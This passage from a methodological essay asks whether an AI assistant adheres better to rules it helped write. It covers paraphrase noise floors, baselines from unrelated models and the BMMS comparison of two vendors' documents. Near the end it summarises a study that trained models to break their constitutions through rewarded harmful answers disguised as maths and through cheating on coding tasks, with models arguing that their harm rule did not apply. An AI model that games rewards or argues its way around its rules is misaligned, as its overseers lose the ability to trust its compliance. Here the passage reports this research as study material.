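where pₐ and qₐ are the shares of replies that make choice a under each rule set. Suppose a model offers a refund in nine of ten replies under set A and six of ten under set B. MMD is (0.9 − 0.6)² + (0.1 − 0.4)² = 0.18. Shuffling these 20 replies would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time, so ten replies per set to one prompt are far too few. Combining the results from many prompts makes the test much more powerful.

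The list of choices should not be too coarse. Gao and colleagues point out that a pass-or-fail measure can miss real differences. In their coding tests, two versions of a Llama model both failed most tasks, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense. For the shop, "offers a refund", "offers a replacement" and "offers neither" would be more informative than "resolves the complaint".

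Failing to find a difference does not show that two rule sets match. A test with 77.4% power misses a real difference more than a fifth of the time. With enough data, though, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, instead start by assuming that two distributions differ by at least a margin chosen in advance. They conclude that the two are equivalent only if the data give enough evidence against that assumption.

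### The circularity problem

The shop wants to explain its own assistant's behaviour, so using that assistant in these tests to match the rule sets would remove the effect that the shop is looking for.

Suppose drafting rules with the model raises adherence by ten points on 10 of the 22 shared obligations and has no effect on the other 12. The true average effect is then about 4.5 points. If the shop keeps only the obligations on which the assistant behaves alike under both sets, it will keep the 12 unaffected ones and find no effect. Rewriting the rules until the assistant's behaviour matches would have the same result, because both methods use the outcome to decide what counts as a fair comparison.

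Comparing the rule sets through another model's replies avoids matching them directly on the assistant's adherence. But those replies depend on how hard the rules are to follow as well as on what they require. If the model often forgot a rule, the rule set would look looser than it is.

Unrelated readers can solve this problem by judging fixed replies against each rule set, as in the table of eight cases. He et al. used this design to study ambiguity. People or an unrelated model should write the replies, and the assistant should not be a reader, so that its adherence can't affect the verdicts.

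The shop should match the sets on the readers' majority verdicts and report dissent separately. Clearer wording reduces dissent without changing the majority, so matching on the majority leaves any effect of clarity in the comparison. Readers can dissent because they interpret a rule differently, not only because they read carelessly. Most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined between their judges came from different interpretations of the specification. In one case, the judges disagreed about whether a home-school curriculum broke a rule on factual accuracy by leaving out relevant information.

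### Similar scores from different constitutions

Researchers often compare rule sets by a total score, such as accuracy on a benchmark, but sets with very different content can get almost the same score. Clifford and colleagues found an example while studying Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that infers a list of principles that could explain people's choices between pairs of AI responses. Researchers test the list by having a model use it to predict choices that were not used to write it. The reconstruction accuracy is the share of these choices that the model predicts correctly.

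On PRISM, a collection of people's preferences about conversations with AI, a constitution produced by DeepSeek v3.1 predicted 65.7% of the test choices, and one produced by GPT-4o mini predicted 66.0%. The two constitutions had few principles in common. DeepSeek's favoured responses that focus on relationships, show understanding of the user's concern or fully embody a character. GPT-4o mini's favoured responses that invite the user to say more, give detailed cleaning steps or offer advice on cash flow.

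Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because the scores were so close, so the pair shows that such a match can happen but not how often. It can happen because the same error totals are compatible with very different levels of agreement. If the two constitutions made their errors on different choices, they would disagree on 34.3% + 34.0% = 68.3% of them and agree on only about 32%. If their errors overlapped almost completely, they would agree on nearly all of them. Only a case-by-case comparison can distinguish these possibilities.

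Reconstruction accuracy depends on both the constitution and the model that applies it. Across the study's experiments, a judge model with the original method's principles in its prompt made the same prediction as a simple majority vote over those principles only 73.4% of the time.

Benchmarks can also miss differences between trained models. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, produced two constitutions of ten principles each. They derived one by applying Inverse Constitutional AI to people's choices alone, and the other from the reasons people gave for their choices, along with general statements about how AI should behave. They trained a Mistral-7B model on each constitution, ran standard benchmarks, and tagged the themes in the models' replies to 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

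| Measure | Reasons and values | Choices alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge), correct | 62.38% | 62.05% |
| BBQ (social bias), correct | 42.32% | 42.66% |
| Replies that reduce harm or redirect the user | 75% | 37% |
| Replies with harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |
| Replies tagged "ethical prompting" | 42% | 16% |

The models scored almost the same on the benchmarks, yet one made harmful suggestions more than three times as often as the other. Most replies had only one human coder, but the gaps are too large for the choice of 100 prompts to explain. A knowledge test is unlikely to detect a difference between constitutions that contain little about knowledge. BBQ scores did differ between the public and company constitutions in the earlier experiment with public input, so a benchmark that detects a difference between one pair of rule sets may miss a difference between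 another pair.

Yang and colleagues show how an average can hide differences between topics and between models. They tested ten models under four conditions: no constitution, a constitution based on the American Medical Association's (AMA) principles, a constitution based on the WHO guidance, and a short "first, do no harm" prompt. The nine other models scored each reply on the same twelve criteria, three for each of four ethical principles. Averaging the published scores for the clinical dilemmas over the ten models gives these results, out of a maximum of 2.

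| Principle | None | AMA | WHO | Do no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.64 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 1.77 | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.80 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 1.89 | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.88 |
| Justice | 1.36 | 1.42 | 1.53 | 1.33 |

Justice varies by 0.20 between conditions and autonomy by about 0.16, while beneficence varies by 0.06 and non-maleficence by less. Beneficence was already close to the maximum, so it had little room to rise. A prompt set made mostly of beneficence cases would make the constitutions look nearly interchangeable.

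The AMA and WHO constitutions also have almost the same overall average, 1.72 and 1.73. The WHO constitution was the best of the four conditions for eight of the ten models, but the collapse of Llama-3-8B pulled its average down. Without that model, the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.06. The shop should therefore report agreement separately for each topic and each reader, since one unusual reader could hide a difference that appears for all the others.

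## Using paraphrases to measure how much wording alone changes adherence

A model may follow one wording of a rule set more reliably than another, even when both require exactly the same things. The invented shop can measure this by rewording each set several times and testing the assistant with every version. The *noise floor* is the difference in adherence between rewordings of the same rule set. If two versions of set A often differ by five points, the five-point gap between sets A and B is weak evidence that the model's participation made a difference.

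### Rewording the rule sets

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write several rewordings of each set, for example ten, that keep every obligation, exception and priority clause.
2. Check that each version still means the same, with the methods used to compare sets A and B, and discard any that don't.
3. Test the assistant with every version on the same conversations, using the same judge.
4. Compare the gap between the two sets' average scores with the differences between versions of one set.

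The shop should finish the second step before it measures adherence, or someone may reject a version as unfaithful because it scored badly. A rewording that changes a requirement makes the noise floor too high, which can hide a real difference between the sets. Rewordings that barely alter the text make the noise floor too low. A faithful rewording may still make a rule more or less ambiguous, and any effect this has on adherence should count as part of the noise floor.

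In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked reworded prompts automatically by giving a model each prompt together with the program that would score the response. The model flagged 2,997 of 3,000 prompts in which they had planted errors. The shop could adapt this check by giving its checker the judge's question about each obligation.

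Nobody seems to have found a kind of rewording that is known to be harmless, so the paraphrases can't be limited to one. When Subasic and colleagues reworded the prompts of judge models, people rated the versions 76 out of 100 for equivalence on average, yet the judges' verdicts varied widely. The researchers sorted the changes into six kinds, such as giving the judge a role or specifying the form of its output, and none was consistently associated with higher agreement.

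The paraphrases should also come from several people and models. Ten paraphrases from one model would probably be worded similarly, so they would cover only part of the range of wording that other writers might produce.

### Wording, conversations and repeated replies

An adherence score can change because the wording changes, because the test conversations change, or because the assistant gives a different reply when it receives the same input again. Suppose the shop tests k wordings of a set on m conversations and collects r replies to each conversation under each wording. The variance of the set's average score is then roughly

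V_w / k + V_c / m + V_r / (k × m × r)

V_w is the variance between wordings, V_c the variance between conversations, and V_r the variance between repeated replies. A fuller formula would add a term for wordings that help in some conversations and hurt in others. Using the same conversations for both rule sets removes most of the V_c term from the gap between their scores, because a hard conversation tends to lower both.

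Collecting more replies reduces only the last term. If the shop tests one wording 10,000 times, it learns very precisely how well the assistant follows that text, but nothing about how well it would follow the same rules in other words. To reduce the first term, the shop has to test more wordings.

Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, show how much wording can matter. They asked seven models factual questions in six African languages. After each correct answer, they sent a follow-up that either called a wrong option correct or only suggested it, and they measured how much more often the models chose that option when it was called correct. They tested three English phrasings of this contrast, built around "Correct answer", "The correct answer is" and "Treat ... as the correct answer". The effects were 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 points, averaging 30.4.

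The 95% interval for the average was 28.4 to 32.3 points when the researchers resampled only the questions, and 20.7 to 42.0 when they also resampled the phrasings. More questions would narrow the first interval but do little to narrow the second. Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because it is based on only three phrasings, which Awuni and colleagues warn cannot represent all possible ones. A standard interval that allows for such a small sample of phrasings would run from about 2 to 58 points.

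Chance variation between samples can also look like an effect of wording. Suppose the true standard deviation between wordings is 3 points, but the shop scores each wording on only 100 checks. At about 83% adherence, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so the observed standard deviation would be about 4.8. The shop has to subtract the variance due to chance from the observed variance, and it can estimate the chance variance by running each wording twice.

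Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026), in *AlienBench*, had ten models describe alien creatures, and scored from 0 to 10 how far each creature departed from Earth animals. Under different wordings of the basic request, the models' scores differed by a median of 1.21 points. Each model answered each reworded prompt only ten times, and scores for replies to the original prompt had a typical standard deviation of 1.7 points, so chance alone would produce differences of about half a point. The rest is probably due to wording, and it was enough to change the ranking of the models. The median correlation between rankings from two wordings was 0.75.

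### Where the five-point gap falls

In the invented example, adherence has a standard deviation of 3 points across wordings of either set. If the sets do not really differ, the gap between their averages should fall within this range 95% of the time:

±1.96 × 3 × √(2/k)

With one text per set, the range is ±8.3 points, and two rewordings of the same set would differ by at least five points about a quarter of the time. With ten texts per set, the range shrinks to ±2.6 points, and wording alone would be very unlikely to produce a five-point gap between the averages.

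The calculation above leaves out chance variation in the replies. The table includes it, assuming the checks are independent and split equally among the wordings.

| Wordings per set | 1,000 checks per set | 10,000 checks per set | Unlimited checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.9 | ±8.4 | ±8.3 |
| 10 | ±4.2 | ±2.8 | ±2.6 |

Spreading the original 1,000 checks over ten wordings cuts the range by more than half, and the only extra work is the rewording. Running ten times as many checks on one wording narrows the range by only half a point.

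These figures assume that the wordings are independent samples of how someone might reasonably have phrased the rules, that the spread is the same for both sets, and that the scores are roughly normally distributed. The formula also treats the standard deviation as known. If the shop estimates it from ten wordings of each set, an estimate of 3 is compatible with a true value from about 2.3 to 4.4. At 4.4, the range with ten wordings per set would be ±3.9 points, still below five.

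Averaging over ten wordings may also change the gap itself. The shop observed a five-point gap between the two original texts, but the narrower range applies to the difference between the two averages. If the averages also differ by five points, wording is an unlikely explanation, but if they differ by only two, much of the original gap probably came from how the two texts happened to be phrased.

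If the shop only wants to choose between the two texts it already has, it can test each one many times and keep the better one. It needs the noise floor only if it wants to credit the gap to something other than phrasing. Even then, ten rewordings of set A are all versions of one draft, so they cannot show how much a second drafting session with the model would have differed from the first.

### How large is the effect of wording?

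Published estimates range from almost nothing to more than 60 points, partly because researchers reworded very different things and used different scoring methods.

Dong and colleagues took 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, and wrote nine variants of each. GPT-5 satisfied 95.9% of the original prompts, but it satisfied both the original and all nine variants for only 78.4% of the 541, a relative drop of 18.3%. The largest drop among the 46 models was 61.8%, for the very small Qwen3-0.6B.

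Only three of the nine variants were rewordings. Three others added an unrelated requirement, and three changed the task or the requirement itself, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450". Counting only the original and its three rewordings, GPT-5 passed all four in 90.4% of cases.

The score also gives credit only when a model passes every version. A model that passed each version independently 95.9% of the time would pass all four only 85% of the time, and all ten only 66%. GPT-5 did better than that, so its drop could have occurred even if every version were just as easy as the original. The experiment shows that success on one phrasing doesn't guarantee success on another. The shop needs to know whether average adherence changes with wording, and the experiment doesn't show that it does.

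Rewording does sometimes change averages. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) had models play the participants in published psychology experiments and scored how well the results agreed with the human findings. They tried three wordings of the same instructions with two models and two experiments. The gap between the best and worst wording was 1.3, 2.4, 6.0 and 13.3 points in the four combinations of model and experiment.

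In each combination, this gap was smaller than the gap between four ways of describing the participants, which ranged from 3.2 to 24.4 points. However, the highest and lowest of four scores tend to be about 20% further apart than those of three, even if nothing else differs. In the closest case, 3.2 points against 2.4, this effect accounts for much of the difference. Three wordings also give only a rough estimate of the spread, since the true standard deviation could be six times the estimate.

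Awuni and colleagues report the most extreme result. For one model, Qwen3-8B, in one language, Twi, paraphrasing the follow-up reduced the share of replies that chose the wrong option from 70.8% (34 of 48) to 4.2% (2 of 48). Chance cannot explain this drop, but the paraphrase might have changed the meaning. When two groups of native speakers reviewed 36 other prompts for the study, they agreed on whether to accept or revise only 29 of them. Some of their disagreements were about how certain a phrase sounded, which the experiment was trying to control.

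In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied why models choose to help a person or animal at little risk before saving an object that is about to be damaged. Removing sentences such as "human safety takes priority" from the reasoning of three Qwen models lowered the share of such choices by 10 to 15 points. As a control, they paraphrased the sentences instead, and found no reliable shift.

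In a related test, they reworded the models' earlier statements about which side faced the greater risk. The share of choices that favoured the object fell from 39.8% to 38.8% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 97.1% to 91.4% for dots3-note-prev. The second drop is larger than the shop's gap, so the study doesn't prove that paraphrases are harmless. Rewording models' own statements may also have a different effect from rewording rules.

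Rewording removes some differences between conditions but not others. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), changing a model's deployment context shifted its decisions significantly in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the questions did so in 10%. The effect of context also appeared with the new wording. But the study tested only one alternative wording, so we can infer little about the effect of others.

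In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5's economic score on a political questionnaire shifted by 2.125 points between languages with the original questions, but by only −0.031 with paraphrases made by machine-translating the questions into German and back. Across models and languages, answers to the original and paraphrased questions correlated at 0.79 to 0.97. A high correlation between versions therefore doesn't guarantee that a difference in averages will persist when the questions are paraphrased, because shifting every answer by the same amount doesn't change the correlation.

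The noise floor also depends on the number of rules. Suppose rewording shifts adherence to each of set A's 24 rules independently, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The shifts partly cancel, so the average shift across the set has a standard deviation of only 15/√24, or about 3 points. Rewording can therefore have a large effect on a single prompt even when the noise floor for the whole rule set is small.

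If a style change affects every rule in the same way, as with the conditional phrasing that lowered coding agents' compliance, its effect does not cancel out across rules. The shop's rewordings should therefore include changes to the overall style as well as to individual rules, as long as they don't change the requirements.

Some rules need many more wordings than others. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) uses 26 wordings for each rule in the profiles of simulated people. For a rule about disliking unequal outcomes, half of the wordings moved the result in the opposite direction from the others, with effects ranging from −1.18 to +0.76 standard deviations. Anyone who tested only one wording could have found a strong effect in either direction. The shop can start with ten wordings, calculate the range of effects, and add more if the range is too wide.

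### How scoring can create or hide variation

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the measured accuracy of Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% when a program chose the answer option to which the model assigned the highest probability. The standard deviation was 0.28. When another model read the written answers and compared them with the correct ones, it was only 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the second method, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation, but 0.017 would fit.)

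Human raters largely agreed with the judge model, so it was not simply passing every answer. A program can also grade well if it recognises equivalent answers, as the one for mathematics problems did. The models' answers still changed between templates. Across all the benchmarks, the raters gave the same verdict under all 12 templates for only 73% of questions, and for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Gains on some questions must have offset losses on others, since the average stayed nearly the same.

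This argument does not explain every large effect. Rigid matching is unlikely to have caused the drops that Dong and colleagues found, because a program that counts words will not mark a correct answer wrong for its phrasing. The templates also varied how the questions were asked, whereas the shop would vary the rules themselves. And the shop's judge has to interpret a rule, which is harder than comparing an answer with a known solution.

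Judge models also add variation. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares a judge's agreement across rewordings of its prompt with its agreement across repeated runs of one prompt. Agreement was lower across rewordings than across repeated runs, by 0.18 when judges rated coherence and by 0.03 to 0.06 on three other tasks. An inconsistent judge can make wording look less important than it is. The measured effect of rewording was smaller for judges whose answers already varied between identical runs, because they had less agreement to lose.

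In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), changing only the design of the rating scale, such as its number of points, also moved about one text in five into a different category. But when Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, had a judge rescore 1,000 responses with a second set of scoring instructions, 98.6% of the yes-or-no labels stayed the same.

A judge that reads the reworded rules may apply one version more strictly than another, even if its instructions and scale stay fixed. Since all versions of a set are supposed to mean the same thing, the shop can have the judge score every reply against one fixed list of that set's obligations. It can separately measure how much the wording affects the judge by having the judge score the same replies under different wordings of the rules, so that any change in score comes from the judge.

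### Varying the order of the clauses

The order of rules is also partly a matter of presentation, and rewording a set usually doesn't change it. Che and Wu vary both wording and order in experiments on how models trade off values such as honesty and privacy. They wrote constitutions of 11 and 26 clauses, with three wordings of each clause, and present them in five fixed orders. When a prompt contains only one instruction, they use five paraphrases of it.

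To test one priority, they reverse the clause that states it and keep the wording and order of the other clauses the same. For example, one version puts keeping people safe above completing the user's task, and the other does the opposite. A difference in results between the two versions therefore cannot come from the phrasing or position of the surrounding clauses.

Che and Wu use these constitutions to predict and steer a model's choices from its internal activations, but the same layout would suit a study of adherence. If the shop wrote three wordings of set A and put each in five orders, it would have 15 texts. It could then average adherence over the orders to see how much wording matters, and over the wordings to see how much order matters. If it instead gave every new wording a new order, it would still get a noise floor, but it could not tell whether wording or order had caused the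 variation.

The separate figures are useful because position affects some rules far more than others. In the study with 26 wordings per rule, the researchers moved each rule from the end of a simulated person's profile to just after its opening. The effect of a rule about cooperating if others do fell from 12.0 points to 4.1. A rule about maximising money had an effect of 78.6 points, which changed by only 0.2. Rules with weak effects are probably the most easily overshadowed by the text after them.

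### Rules in the model's own style

Since the model helped write set A, the assistant may follow it better just because its phrasing is close to how the model usually writes. Having other people reword the set would remove this advantage, so average adherence across their versions would understate how well the assistant follows the original.

No study described here directly tests whether a model better follows the phrasing it prefers when drafting. The idea is plausible, but the indirect evidence gives it little support. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can write variations of a prompt but cannot tell which will work best. A model's preference is therefore poor evidence of better adherence, although current models may be better judges than those of 2025.

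Results from Anand and Chattaraj's rewritten lists even suggest the opposite, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower with its own rewriting while GPT-5-mini scored higher. But Claude had changed more than the phrasing, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of style.

A crossed test would separate style from content. The shop's own model, a model from another developer and a person would each reword both sets. They should work from the coders' lists of obligations, with all definitions and exceptions, because editing the original text would probably keep some of its phrasing. The results in the table are invented, and each figure is an average over five rewordings.

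| Reworded by | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own model | 86% | 84% |
| Another model | 84% | 82% |
| A person | 83% | 81% |

Set A scores two points higher than set B whoever rewords them, so two points come from content. Either set scores three points higher when the assistant's own model rewords it than when a person does. These two differences add up to the gap between the original texts, since the model helped to phrase set A and staff phrased set B. Rewording by the other model raises scores by only one point over a person's, so the other two points might come from familiarity.

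Thirty texts are too few to establish most of these differences. With a standard deviation of 3 points between wordings, the margin of error is ±2.1 points for the difference in content and ±2.6 for the difference between any two rewriters. Only the three-point advantage of the assistant's own model over a person exceeds its margin. The shop would need at least 18 rewordings from each rewriter to bring the margin between rewriters below two points.

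Even if the shop's model reliably follows rules better in its own wording, the reason might be that its writing is clearer. To find out, the shop could run the same texts with the other model as the assistant. If both assistants do best with the texts from the shop's model, those texts are probably clearer. If each does best with its own, familiarity is the better explanation. The shop could then get the same advantage by having staff decide the rules and asking its model only to rephrase them.

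## Separating a rule set's difficulty from the effect of its authorship

Even after the shop has compared content, length and ambiguity, one rule set may be easier to follow for reasons nobody measured. For instance, it may contain more rules that models follow anyway, such as being polite. The shop can estimate the combined effect of such differences by giving both sets to models that had no part in writing either. If those models also follow set A better than set B, set A is probably easier, and authorship can explain only the amount by which the assistant's gap in adherence exceeds theirs.

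### Subtracting the gap that unrelated models show

Let Y(m, A) be the adherence of model m to set A. For a model w that helped write set A, and k unrelated models u:

advantage = [Y(w, A) − Y(w, B)] − (1/k) Σ [Y(u, A) − Y(u, B)]

Economists call this a difference in differences. In the invented example, the assistant's gap is 86 − 81 = 5 points. Suppose three models from other developers have gaps of 2, 3 and 4 points on the same conversations. Their average gap is 3 points, so the assistant's gap is 2 points larger.

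The unrelated models don't have to be as capable as the assistant, because the formula uses only the gap between each model's two scores. The judge's strictness also cancels out if it is the same for every response. But the formula assumes that set A would be easier than set B by the same amount for every model if authorship had no effect.

That assumption can fail even for small differences in wording. In the purchasing test by Okamoto and colleagues, GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 responded similarly whether the regulation used a strong verb such as "must" or a weaker one. Grok and DeepSeek differed most between directive wording and a neutral statement of fact. If set A used "must" more often than set B, a baseline of Qwen and Llama might show no difference in difficulty. Grok would then seem to have an advantage on set A that came only from the verbs.

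Adding unrelated models helps only up to a point. If the gap varies between models with a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the advantage with k baseline models is about s × √(1 + 1/k). Adding models shrinks 1/k, but the 1 remains because the assistant may differ from the average model for reasons unrelated to authorship. In the invented example, s is 1 point. Even if the shop knew s exactly, the margin of error would be ±2.3 points, larger than the 2-point advantage.

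A real advantage might also arise because the model suggested rules it already tended to follow, rather than because it took part in writing them. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) had six model families draft constitutions and found that each family produced a different mix of clauses, with varying emphasis on governance, absolute prohibitions and interaction with humans. If a model's draft reflects its existing habits, the model could score best on that draft even with no record of having written it.

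### BMMS: two vendors' documents and six models

Rhodes and Singer used unrelated models to compare Claude's Constitution with OpenAI's Model Spec. They extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including financial regulations and AI laws, and 572 of these came from the two vendors' documents. Three models from different providers judged whether an AI assistant could follow or break each obligation in a single response or tool call. At least two of the three agreed that it could for 489 obligations. Rhodes and Singer removed 88 of these because testing them would have meant requesting prohibited content, and four more never entered the test. That left 397 obligations, 295 of them from the two vendors' documents.

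An expert checked 60 of the extracted obligations without knowing which ones the panel had accepted. For the vendors' documents, the expert agreed with 17 of the 18 acceptances in the sample but would have kept 10 of the 18 rejections. Many passages in these documents describe how the assistant behaves without stating a rule, and the panel often rejected them. The results therefore cover the more rule-like parts of each document.

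Extraction was faithful for 53 of the 56 items that had a source passage, but it sometimes dropped a qualifying clause. A model that correctly applied the missing exception would lose marks. This could hide a model's advantage on its own vendor's document, since a model trained on that document is most likely to have learned its exceptions.

The table shows the weighted compliance scores as percentages.

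| Model | Model Spec | Constitution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.6 | 94.0 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.7 | 91.8 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 79.2 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.1 | 71.2 | 8.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.4 | 74.8 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6 | 77.9 | 12.3 |

Every model scored higher on the Constitution, including GPT-4o, and the three unrelated models did so by an average of (8.1 + 8.4 + 12.3) / 3 = 9.6 points. Without the last three rows, the Claude models' results would look like a strong preference for their own constitution. Subtracting the 9.6-point baseline leaves an advantage of 3.8 points for Haiku and 2.5 for Sonnet. GPT-4o's vendor wrote the Model Spec, so its gap and the baseline are both negative, and the same subtraction gives −12.3 − (−9.6) = −2.7 points.

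The intervals run from −1.6 to 9.1 for Haiku, from −2.8 to 7.8 for Sonnet and from −7.2 to 1.8 for GPT-4o. All three include zero, so there is no clear evidence that any of the models follows a document better because its own vendor wrote it. The intervals also don't show that the effect is negligible, which would take an equivalence test.

The unrelated models' gaps differ by up to 4.2 points, more than any of the three estimated advantages. The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal:

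| Baseline | Haiku | Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three unrelated models | +3.8 | +2.5 | −2.7 |
| Gemini and Gemma | +5.1 | +3.8 | −4.0 |
| Llama alone | +1.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, which may be why their gaps are so similar. Rhodes and Singer calculated their intervals by resampling the rules, so the intervals do not include the uncertainty from testing only three unrelated models. If those three were a random sample of models, the gap for a fourth could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to 21 points.

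The average of the two vendors' advantages doesn't depend on the baseline, because a different baseline would raise one advantage by as much as it lowered the other. For Haiku and GPT-4o, the average is (3.8 − 2.7) / 2, or about 0.6 points. With Sonnet in place of Haiku, it is −0.1. The shop could use the same design by having two models each help draft a rule set, then testing both models on both sets. It would still have to assume that neither set suits one of the models better for reasons unrelated to authorship.

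These estimates also depend on measuring difficulty in percentage points. Haiku scored 80.6% on the Model Spec, so it could improve by at most 19.4 points, while the unrelated models could improve by about 35. If an easier text instead raises every model's log-odds by the same amount, as in the earlier regression for density, the unrelated models' results predict 86.8% for Haiku on the Constitution. Its actual 94.0% would then be an advantage of 7.2 points instead of 3.8. Sonnet's advantage would grow from 2.5 to 5.6 points, while GPT-4o's would barely change, at −2.9. The average for Haiku and GPT-4o would rise to about 2 points. The shop can limit this problem by choosing unrelated models that score about as well as its assistant.

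Rhodes and Singer also found that the signs of the three advantages stayed the same whether they counted mandatory rules as much as softer ones or seven times as much. The signs also held under a stricter admission standard that left 172 of the 397 obligations, although the estimates moved to +4.0, +5.0 and −7.4. Only 31 of those 172 obligations came from the Constitution.

### What changing the judge did

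Claude Opus 4.5 judged the main results, so it might have favoured the Claude models. To check, Rhodes and Singer had Gemini 3.7 Flash re-score 1,732 stored responses and GPT-5.4 re-score 940. Gemini's scores averaged 3.7 points higher than the original judge's, and GPT-5.4's averaged 9.8 points lower. Each new judge ranked the models in the same order as Claude Opus 4.5 had, except for one pair whose scores were 2 points apart.

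There is little sign that Claude Opus 4.5 favoured Claude models as a judge. If it had, they should have lost ground under the other judges, Gemini and GPT-5.4. Relative to the average change, Haiku gained 0.8 points under both, while Sonnet lost 1.7 under Gemini and gained 4.5 under GPT-5.4.

A difference in differences cancels out a judge's general strictness, but not a tendency to treat a particular model differently on a particular document. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, scores fell by 5.9 points for models tested on their own vendor's document and by 11.5 points otherwise. That 5.6-point gap is larger than any of the three estimated advantages. Part of it probably arises because the judges disagreed most about the weaker models' responses, and those models have no document of their own in the test. Rhodes and Singer acknowledge that they re-scored too few responses to show that differences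 between scores hold under a different judge.

### Vendor authorship is not participation

BMMS tests whether models do better on their own developer's rules, not whether a model follows rules better after helping to write them. A model could do well on its developer's rules because the developer trained it on that text, or because the same staff shaped both the model and the rules.

GPT-4o may not have been trained on the version of the Model Spec used in the test, which came out sixteen months after the tested GPT-4o model, dated August 2024. GPT-4o failed 36.2% of the tests of the Model Spec's mandatory rules, compared with about 19% for each Claude model.

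Rhodes and Singer also tested GPT-5.5, which came out after that Model Spec. It scored 9.0 points higher than GPT-4o on the part of the test given to both. But they report no gap between the two documents for GPT-5.5, so it may just be better at following rules in general.

### Keeping the text identical

If the rules are word for word the same in both conditions, there is no difference in difficulty to subtract. The researcher varies only how the rules came about, or what the prompt says about it, and so estimates a direct effect of authorship. The shop could test each of its sets with two introductory sentences. These results are invented:

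| Introductory sentence | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| "You helped write these rules." | 87% | 82% |
| "Our staff wrote these rules." | 86% | 81% |

Set A scores five points higher under either sentence, so the gap comes from the text of the rules. Saying that the assistant took part adds one point to either set. The shop would need to test several wordings of each sentence to be sure the one point came from the claim and not its phrasing.

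The sentences should also carry equal authority. Okamoto and colleagues found that compliance with the purchasing regulation collapsed in every model when the prompt included a manager's authorization or a board policy on costs. Those additions may have given the assistant a competing instruction, so they are not pure labels. Still, "management approved these rules" could affect an assistant through management's authority, regardless of who wrote the rules.

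The closest published experiment on AI models varies the reason given for a fixed list of rules. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions that share five rules: be honest, avoid causing harm, never cheat on an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The first gave no reason for the rules. The second stated that they bind the model because its constitution assigns them. The third derived the other four rules from the one about America. When asked to explain their choices, the models trained on the second and third constitutions gave the reasons they had learned.

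Khursheed and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking the rules. In one experiment, the models received rewards for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The three models ended up about equally harmful, and they argued about as often that their rule against harm did not apply. In another, which rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the two models with stated reasons differed by no more than repeated training runs did. (The researchers left out the model without reasons.)

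The stated basis therefore seems to matter little in this setting, even though Li and colleagues found that adding reasons reduced policy misuse. However, Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution before reinforcement learning, so they could easily have missed a small effect. The added reasons also made some of the constitutions longer than others. None of the constitutions claimed that the model had helped to write it. A fourth version that made this claim, in place of an equally long statement about another author, would come much closer to testing the effect of participation.

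### Two human precedents

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about whether people perform better at work when they help set their goals. Gary Latham's study of equally hard goals had found no benefit from participation, while Miriam Erez had found one. They designed a series of experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator, and the three published the results in 1988. Much of the disagreement came from how the experimenters had assigned the goals. People given a goal with a reason and some encouragement did about as well as people who had helped set one, but people given only a brief instruction did worse.

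This is another reason not to leave set A's drafting conversation in the assistant's context while giving set B as a bare list, since the assistant would then see explanations only for set A's rules.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, compared the effect of the same rule when a group voted for it and when a computer imposed it. They put 276 students into groups of four to play a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. After ten rounds, the students voted on whether to fine anyone who did this. A computer then randomly chose whether to count each group's votes. If the votes didn't count, the computer randomly chose whether to impose the fine. Students learned whether the fine applied and whether the vote or the computer had decided.

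In the next round, 72% of students cooperated when their group had voted in the fine, compared with 50% when the computer had imposed it. But supporters of the fine made up 76% of students in the groups that voted it in and only 52% in the groups where the computer imposed it. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore compared students who had voted the same way. Among supporters, 82% cooperated when their group had voted in the fine and 58% when the computer had imposed it. Among opponents, the figures were 41% and 42%.

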